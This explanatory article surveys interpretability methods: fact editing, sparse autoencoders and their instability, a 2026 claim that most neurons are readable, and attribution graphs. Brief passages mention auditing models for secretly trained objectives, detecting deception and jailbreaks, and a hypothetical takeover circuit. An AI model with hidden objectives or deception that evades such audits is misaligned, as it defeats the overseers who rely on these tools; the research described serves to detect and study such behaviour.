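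Fine-tuning makes more sense when there are many fairly stable facts to add and the extra time retrieval takes per query matters. The engineer should train on all the facts together and choose the layer by experiment. Ren and colleagues did not include this improved form of fine-tuning in their comparison, so their results don't establish that retrieval would beat it.

A direct editing method such as ROME is mainly useful for experiments on how a model stores facts, or for a very small number of corrections where neither alternative is practical. Before relying on an edit, an engineer should test the edited model with open-ended prompts and questions about related facts, and compare its answers to unrelated questions with the original model's. They should repeat these tests after the last edit in a series, since later edits may undo earlier ones.

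## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Circuit searches and fact editing mostly work on parts that the architecture provides, such as attention heads and MLP layers. If superposition is real, these parts are poor units for identifying concepts, because many features overlap in them. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a network in superposition acts like a noisy simulation of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the neurons of that hypothetical network. It is a small network, trained on the activations of a finished language model, that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The language model itself stays unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether neurons need to be broken down this way at all.

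### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let h be an activation, for example the residual stream at one token. The encoder turns h into a longer list of numbers, z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all learned during training. The function σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) expanded the 768 numbers of a GPT-2 activation into 16,384. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z gives the strength of that direction in the reconstruction. Researchers call each entry of z a latent or a feature. The word "feature" can mislead because the model itself may not use that direction.

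The standard loss has two terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_F),

where F is the number of entries in z. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most entries to zero, and α sets its weight. Without pressure towards sparsity, an SAE with so many entries could copy h perfectly without separating anything. A TopK SAE applies this pressure differently. It has no penalty but keeps only the k largest entries of z for each token and sets the rest to zero.

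In a made-up example, each activation h has two numbers, and the SAE has three directions: "starts with L" at (1, 0), "animal" at (0, 1) and "lion" at (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction, b and c are zero, and k is 1. The token "lion" has the activation (3, 4).

1. The encoder computes 3 for "starts with L", 4 for "animal" and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for "lion".
2. TopK keeps the largest, so z is (0, 0, 5).
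3. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly right.

The SAE reconstructs other activations less accurately. For (5, 4), the encoder computes 5, 4 and 6.2. The SAE keeps only 6.2 and returns (3.72, 4.96), with a squared error of 1.28² + 0.96² = 2.56.

With the L1 penalty instead of TopK, z could also be (3, 4, 0), which reconstructs "lion" just as exactly. But if α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for (3, 4, 0) and 0.5 for (0, 0, 5), so training favours the single direction. The penalty also makes the SAE learn activations that are too low, because lowering the 5 to 4.95 adds an error of only 0.0025 and reduces the penalty by 0.005. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) proposed gated SAEs because of problems with the L1 penalty. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each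 feature and sets activations below it to zero.

### Absorption and splitting

In the example, the "starts with L" feature is inactive on a word that starts with L because the more specific "lion" feature already covers the first letter. Researchers call this feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe this case from earlier work by Chanin and colleagues. Absorption occurs because the training objective favors activating one feature instead of two. This makes it risky to rely on a single feature to detect a property, since the feature may track the property in most texts but miss it in the cases that have their own, more specific feature.

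In a related problem called splitting, one feature in a small SAE may become several narrower features in a larger one. Researchers have also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and broken its features into more specific ones. How finely an SAE divides concepts therefore depends partly on the size the researcher chose, so the number of features doesn't measure how many concepts the model has. In a 2025 review of their own SAE work, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described Matryoshka SAEs, which use a modified loss, as substantial progress on absorption.

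### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's research made SAEs popular. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues applied them to a small one-layer transformer and reported features that were easier to interpret than its neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features and was trained on residual stream activations from the middle of the model.

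The features included the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and in images as well as text. The team also tested how changing features affected the output. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, Claude normally answered "Walk". When the team raised a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum, Claude answered "Walk across the bridge". The team believed that even 34 million features fell orders of magnitude short of a complete set.

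Nobody outside Anthropic could rerun this because Claude's weights are private. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) instead tested whether the results transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The basic results transferred. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation was higher for sentences closer to the topic. When the feature was strengthened, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

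### Labels that mislead

An SAE with thousands of features needs automatic labels. Usually, a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

Ronge and colleagues found feature labels that fit some texts but not others. In layer 29, a feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed this feature and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts was also active on other words containing "mor". Another, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", activated just as readily on text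 about the exposure of a photograph.

These are hand-picked cases, so they don't show how often labels fail. Some other labels held up in both reading and steering, including an abstract one for expressions of regret and sadness. The failures do show that a label needs to be tested on negative examples chosen to disprove it. Because passages about espresso and cappuccino can't distinguish a coffee feature from a "coff" feature, the test needs something like a funeral passage that contains the word "coffin".

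Smith and colleagues point out that an average score over randomly drawn features can also hide a few uninterpretable ones that are active all the time, because it gives them little weight. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

### High scores on untrained models

If interpretability scores measured what a model has learned, they should fall sharply for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models, on the same models before any training and on versions with random weights. One version replaced each weight matrix with noise that had the same overall mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random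 vector for every token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. It was then shown passages with certain tokens marked and had to classify whether the marks showed where the feature was active. Scores were reported as AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model studied, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random weights was larger in small models, consistent with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

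This is probably because a feature can be easy to describe and still trivial. Even with random weights, the word "river" starts from the same vector every time, and a feature that responds only to "river" gets an excellent score. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect of more abstract features, but stayed low in the random models. Features of trained models can therefore do more than detect single words, but the usual score does not show whether they do. A high score is evidence that someone can describe when a feature is active, and comparison with an untrained copy of the model is a good test of whether the description reflects anything learned.

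### Different seeds, different features

SAE training starts from random weights. If the features belong to the model, a second run with a different seed should find them again. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the two SAEs' features one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible.

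A feature counted as shared between two training runs with different seeds if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

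Some unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses features that another run would have found.

To test which features recur across training runs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that feature. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

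Next they removed features from the reconstruction and inserted the result into GPT-2 in place of the real activation. Removing stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more of the unstable features because these are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features. The two groups also differ in content. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones.

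Both findings can be true because two runs can share a minority of their features and still share most of the signal. In a made-up example, 30 of 100 features are each active on one token in 50, and the other 70 on one token in 5,000. The 30 account for about 98% of all activity. If only those 30 reappear in a second run, the two runs share 30% of their features but nearly everything that matters for reconstruction.

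The settings differ as well. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and their Llama SAEs had eight times as many features as the GPT-2 SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

A third part of the explanation is that unstable features are less random than they look. Together, the unstable features from one run span much the same region of activation space as those from another, and two runs can describe the same region equally well with different sets of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but a given direction in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They caution that this may not explain every unstable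 feature in a real model.

The removal test covered only GPT-2, so it doesn't show whether the shared 30% carry most of the signal in Llama. The stability results cover more models. In Gemma 2 2B, 48 to 68% of features were stable and at most 4% were unstable, depending on the layer and dictionary size. But 47% were unstable in one Pythia-160M setting, so an engineer can't assume a dictionary is stable without checking.

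The type of SAE makes a large difference, as these results for GPT-2 show. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
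| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The oldest design is the most reproducible and the least accurate. Longer training made TopK features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Pooling features from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and briefly training the result worked better. This produced a much more stable SAE with almost the same accuracy, but it requires several training runs.

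Stability also passes the random-weights control, which description scores fail. For SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, though many descriptions still scored well. But a stable feature can still be wrong, because every run could make the same mistake. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and their SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Heap and colleagues got near-perfect recovery in a simpler artificial setting with the right penalty. Recovery evidently depends on how hard the artificial data are, and nobody knows which case a real language model resembles.

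### SAE features against plain probes

Researchers can test whether SAEs help with a practical task, such as classification, even without a list of a model's true features. An ordinary linear probe computes w · h + b from the whole activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features should be less able to learn such patterns, and so might work better on new kinds of input.

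Smith and colleagues tested this on detecting harmful requests with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, some of which included jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. For the hardest test they used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training examples. To make the labels less obvious, they also included harmful-looking prompts that were harmless because the user asked only for synonyms of key words in the text or for the text in capitals.

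The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

When the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation h, it also did significantly worse on the new prompts. This suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information, which no choice of SAE features could recover.

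In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers and fitted a logistic regression to them. They ran the tests on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

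The test simulates two engineers who each pick whichever method does best on validation data. The first has only the baselines, while the second can also choose SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, the second engineer chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and had slightly worse final results overall than the first. An extra option can hurt results if it sometimes looks best on the validation data by luck.

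SAE probes brought no average improvement even when data were poor, which is where they should have their best chance. This held with as few as two training examples and when one answer made up only 5% of the data. They also did no better than logistic regression when up to half the labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance because the text was in another language, logistic regression generally did better. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a recurring pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the team tried harder to find a strong baseline.

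Results on the MIB benchmark agree, since SAE features located intermediate values no better than the raw entries of an activation did. Smith and colleagues also cite others' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge. They decided to make basic SAE research a lower priority, though they did not conclude that SAEs are useless. They doubt that related methods such as transcoders, which imitate the computation of a layer, will change their assessment soon.

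### SAEs as a tool for discovery

Defenders of SAEs reply that classification is the wrong test. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of, while an SAE produces candidate concepts without labels. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks, whose research uses SAEs, argued that even a perfect SAE might not give better sparse probes, because the experiment tests whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on few concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept. The finding about lost information supports this answer for the SAEs DeepMind tested.

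There is modest evidence that SAE features help researchers discover unexpected patterns in their data. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed through SAE features that harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, and removed these differences. Removing them also helped the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned the same cues. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could expose spurious patterns and faulty datasets about as well as SAEs.

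Methods that don't use SAEs also worked well in other examples. Marks and colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed a person's profession from a biography. A person read the feature descriptions and removed the features about gender, so they did not need data that separated gender from profession. Later work found that deleting gendered words also worked well. In an auditing game, teams looked for an objective that others had secretly trained into a model. SAEs were among the tools, but Marks concedes that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative.

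These simpler methods worked because they suited the tasks. Deleting gendered words works when the unwanted concept appears in particular words, and searching the training data requires access to it. The case for SAEs is stronger when an engineer has neither labels nor a good guess, or when the concept has no obvious wording. Few comparisons so far cover such cases. Another participant in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can reveal useful groups in data even if nobody claims they are the true ones, and Marks largely agreed.

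### What a full set costs

A probe needs a few hundred or thousand examples and little computation, but training SAEs for a whole model takes far more computation. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, used more than 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, so a fifth of that is roughly 6.3 × 10²². A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or 175,000 hours. At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, that would cost $210,000 to $350,000.

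The estimate leaves out running Gemma to produce the activations and storing about 20 million gigabytes of them. It also assumes fast, low-precision arithmetic, so the true figure may be higher. Training with several seeds would multiply the figure. According to Paulo and Belrose, Gemma Scope used the same seed throughout, so its users can't check whether features are stable across seeds without training their own SAEs.

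An engineer who works with an open model can avoid most of this expense by starting from a public SAE. For chat models, Smith and colleagues recommend taking an SAE trained on ordinary text and training it further on some chat data, which worked about as well as training a new one from scratch.

### Uses that the evidence supports

An SAE is a reasonable choice for exploring unfamiliar model behaviour or a suspicious dataset, especially if a public one exists. Its features are then hypotheses. Before acting on one, an engineer should:

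- test the label on passages that share its wording but not its meaning, and on passages that share its meaning but not its wording
- look for the same direction in an SAE trained with another seed
- change the feature and check whether the output shifts as the label predicts
- try to find the same thing by keyword search, clustering or a plain probe.

Engineers who want to detect a concept they can already label should first try a linear probe on the raw activations. An SAE feature is worth the extra work only if it outperforms the probe on new kinds of input.

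SAEs do not support claims about what a model lacks, so they can't fulfill some researchers' hope of listing all of a model's features and thereby establishing, for example, that it would never lie. Absorption can stop a feature from activating on inputs where it applies, an SAE trained with one random seed can miss features that another seed finds, and the reconstruction can lose the relevant information. Failing to find a deception feature in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

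## The 2026 claim that most single neurons are readable

Training an SAE is worthwhile only if a model's own neurons are too hard to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons in modern language models are readable as they are. He had earlier helped establish the opposite view, partly through a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL.

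### Scoring an explanation by simulation

OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) scored each explanation of a neuron by how well it predicted the neuron's activations.

1. GPT-4 read passages on which the neuron was strongly active, along with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description.
2. A language model received only the description and some other passages, and estimated the neuron's activation at each token.
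3. The team compared these simulated activations with the real ones.

The score was based on their correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²),

where aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are the averages. A perfect simulation scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0. The square of r is roughly the share of the variation in the neuron's activations that the explanation accounts for.

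By the project's most generous measure, GPT-4 explained more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. The same year, the median neuron in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for human raters, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

A neuron with a single theme can still get a low score if its description is too narrow. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 8 on "diy", 8 on "yourself" and 0 on two unrelated tokens. If GPT-4 describes it as "the abbreviation DIY", the simulated activations might be 10, 0, 0 and 0. Then r is 40 ÷ √(64 × 75), or 0.58, and the explanation accounts for a third of the variation. Most people would say this neuron has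 one theme, but it would fail the 2023 test with this description and pass with a better one.

### Recursive generalisation instead of superposition

If some neurons seem to mix topics because of superposition, then the combination of topics in each of those neurons is almost arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the topics before they can study them.

Cammarata proposes a different cause, which he calls recursive generalisation. In his account, a neuron that responds to one pattern starts responding to related patterns during training, and then to patterns related to those. Someone who sees only the final list of patterns may find no connection between the first and the last.

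His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as a standard case of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes inhibit it. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

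The new description goes beyond the two old examples. It covers further objects and also identifies some that should leave the neuron inactive, such as a snail's shell. The newsletter Hyperdimensional gives the invented example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which are products of Italy. The example shows how a seemingly random list could have a hidden theme, but also how easily a clever observer could find a theme in many lists afterwards.

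Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence. He reports that almost none of the neurons in the original InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but that 99 to 100% were after he retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons had caused the original neurons to mix concepts, improving the architecture without adding neurons should not have removed the mixing. But the experiments were on an image model, and whether a neuron is "easily interpretable" is still a judgement.

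Even if most neurons are readable, superposition may still occur elsewhere in the model. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and each adds its own fixed vector to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, so many of these vectors have to overlap. A researcher could therefore understand every neuron and still find it hard to separate the neurons' contributions in the residual stream.

### The new counts

The most direct follow-up to the 2023 project uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Working with newer AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times. The margin of sampling error is only about four percentage points, too small to explain the difference from the 2023 figure of 1.7%.

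The figure that attracted the most attention comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

A neuron pole is one end of a neuron's range of activation, positive or negative. Neurons in many recent models have two useful ends because their activation is a product:

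activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h).

Here h is the input to the MLP layer, g and u are vectors learned in training, and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. Since u · h can be negative, the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector w to the residual stream, so a strong positive activation pushes the stream along w and a strong negative one pushes it along −w. GPT-2 XL's neurons have a simpler form, and their activations hardly go below zero.

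Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If an audit of 100 neurons finds that 180 of the 200 poles each have one job, the other 20 poles belong to between 10 and 20 neurons. That leaves 80 to 90 neurons with one job at each pole, and a neuron's two jobs may be different.

### Why the old and new percentages are not comparable

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
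|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | neurons | neurons | neuron poles |
| Requirement | explanation accounts for over half of the variation | one main meaning | one main job |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

The requirement changed the most. In 2023 an explanation had to predict how strongly a neuron would respond to each token. A reader can judge that a neuron has one main meaning even when its explanation fails that test, as in the DIY example. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the essay and the replies to it on his blog thezvi, thinks the work is a real advance but points out that the increase from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

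The explainer also changed. A current system that can run its own experiments may easily describe a neuron that GPT-4 described badly in 2023, so part of the increase probably reflects better tools. The published percentages don't show how large that part is. To measure it, researchers could have a current system explain the same GPT-2 XL neurons and apply the 2023 score to the new explanations.

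Cammarata himself warns that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation the researcher still counts and how broadly they define "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. He also suggests grouping the meanings of a neuron that has two or three, since the network presumably treats them as similar. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this makes the definition too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

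The number of meanings found in a neuron depends partly on the method, and a method built to look for several tends to find more. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a group of AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into single conditions and cluster these by similarity. One version, tested on layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, found about five clusters per neuron. Some of these might be offshoots of one theme by Cammarata's criterion, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

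Cammarata doesn't put much weight on a single number for how readable a network is. He included one because early reviewers felt lost without it, and he regards it as a rough indication.

### What the companion paper adds

In November, a Goodfire team that included Cammarata published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a more technical study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. The team first tested whether weak activations matter by ablating the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations in each run. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This supports focusing on strong activations, although a small average increase in loss could hide serious damage to rare behaviours.

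They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped cases with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and its claim that "most" are readable is more cautious than a claim of 90%.

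The team also used AI agents to write descriptions, which it tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description. Inserting them in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
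- A model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last two results are better evidence than the first. Random text is an easy alternative because it rarely resembles the passages that activate a neuron. The misleading "references to coffee" label in the previous section could have passed such a test, since random text seldom contains coffins. Writing text that strongly activates a neuron requires a description that works for new inputs. The simulation test measures an effect on the model's predictions, but only for strong activations, where descriptions work best.

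### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Some support for the claim predates the essay. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that circuits made of MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. This means researchers can trace a behaviour through relatively few neurons, but it doesn't establish that each of those neurons has one meaning.

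*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is the closest thing to independent support so far. It came out in late November from two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme. They examined what neurons add to the output, not only what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

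One of the paper's examples shows why this measure gives such a favourable result. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, although its inputs mix computer security with the Bible. An engineer could expect it to promote "John", but could not use it to detect discussions of the Bible.

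Shone and Dunlap therefore support the general idea that neurons are more readable than researchers had assumed. They did not repeat Cammarata's audit, and no independent replication of the 90% figure has appeared. The figure remains a working hypothesis from one company, Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February, and OpenAI has held talks with it about an acquisition or partnership, as reported in The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Some of the strongest praise for the essay came from OpenAI employees. This makes outside replication more important, though it is not evidence that the claim is false.

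### Combinations of neurons

Nanda also objects that, even if the 90% figure is right, knowing some of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's description would reveal this. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and frontier models have far more, so researchers can't check every combination one at a time.

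In their work on stored facts, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Readable neurons can therefore make a distributed computation easier to investigate, but someone still has to work out how they combine.

Cammarata accepts part of this. He expects "deception" to consist of many smaller mechanisms that a single label would miss. He proposes mapping the whole network, because each neuron researchers understand limits the possible explanations of the neurons connected to it. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

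### A test that could settle it

A convincing test of the claim about single neurons would fix the rules before anyone saw the results.

1. Choose a random sample of whole neurons, and define in writing what counts as one job and which activations count.
2. Have an explainer write one description for each neuron from one set of texts, then freeze it.
3. Score the frozen descriptions on new text with the 2023 correlation, over the full range of activations as well as the strong ones. Include passages that resemble the description but should leave the neuron inactive.
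4. Strengthen or ablate each neuron, and ask judges who see only the change in output to pick its description from several candidates.
5. Repeat everything on controls.

The controls matter most, because descriptions of SAE features scored well even on models with random weights. Testing neurons from an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the score comes from trivial patterns such as single words. Testing random directions in the same layer, which Tigges and colleagues use as baselines in their circuit analysis, would show whether neurons are more readable than other directions. A third control could test for the looseness that Nanda objects to by mixing the top passages of two unrelated neurons and presenting them as one neuron's. If the explainer often found "one main job" for these artificial neurons too, the 90% figure would mean little.

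Recursive generalisation needs a separate test, because neurons could be readable for another reason. One option is to train the same model from several random seeds and compare which concepts share neurons. Similar combinations should recur across seeds if neurons extend to related concepts over training, but should mostly differ if unrelated concepts share neurons arbitrarily.

### Using single neurons now

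Engineers can try neurons as a source of hypotheses before that test is done, since, unlike an SAE, they need no additional training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons are therefore a sensible first choice when there are no labelled examples to train a classifier on.

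## Attribution graphs of a rhyme and of an addition

Researchers can study how a model's parts combine by using an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced each other and the output while the model processed one prompt. A team at Anthropic introduced the current form of the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. In one especially well-known example, Claude chooses the end of a rhyming line before writing the line. In another, it adds 36 and 59.

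### Replacing the MLP layers

The team starts by training a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of sparsely active features, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. The team prefers a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

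zₙ = σ(Eₙhₙ)

m̂ₙ = D₁,ₙz₁ + D₂,ₙz₂ + … + Dₙ,ₙzₙ

Here hₙ is the residual stream that layer n's features read, zₙ lists the activations of those features, and m̂ₙ is the predicted output of the layer's MLP. E and D are learned matrices, and σ sets activations below a threshold to zero.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The error was about 11.5% for a smaller, 18-layer research model. Replacing all of the smaller model's MLP layers with its transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the model got wrong or that were easy for it.

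A replacement that fails half the time can't explain much, so the team corrects it separately for each prompt. They add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the real MLP output minus the predicted one. They also freeze the scaling factors in layer normalisation and each attention head's pattern, which is how much the head attends to each position. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms force this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

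Each of these choices hides part of the model's computation. Error terms have no interpretation, and sometimes they dominate the graph. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware. Error terms made up almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words, so the team couldn't trace the refusal back to its source.

Freezing attention hides why a head attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which an induction head uses to find "Sally". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how Claude recognised 1945 as correct.

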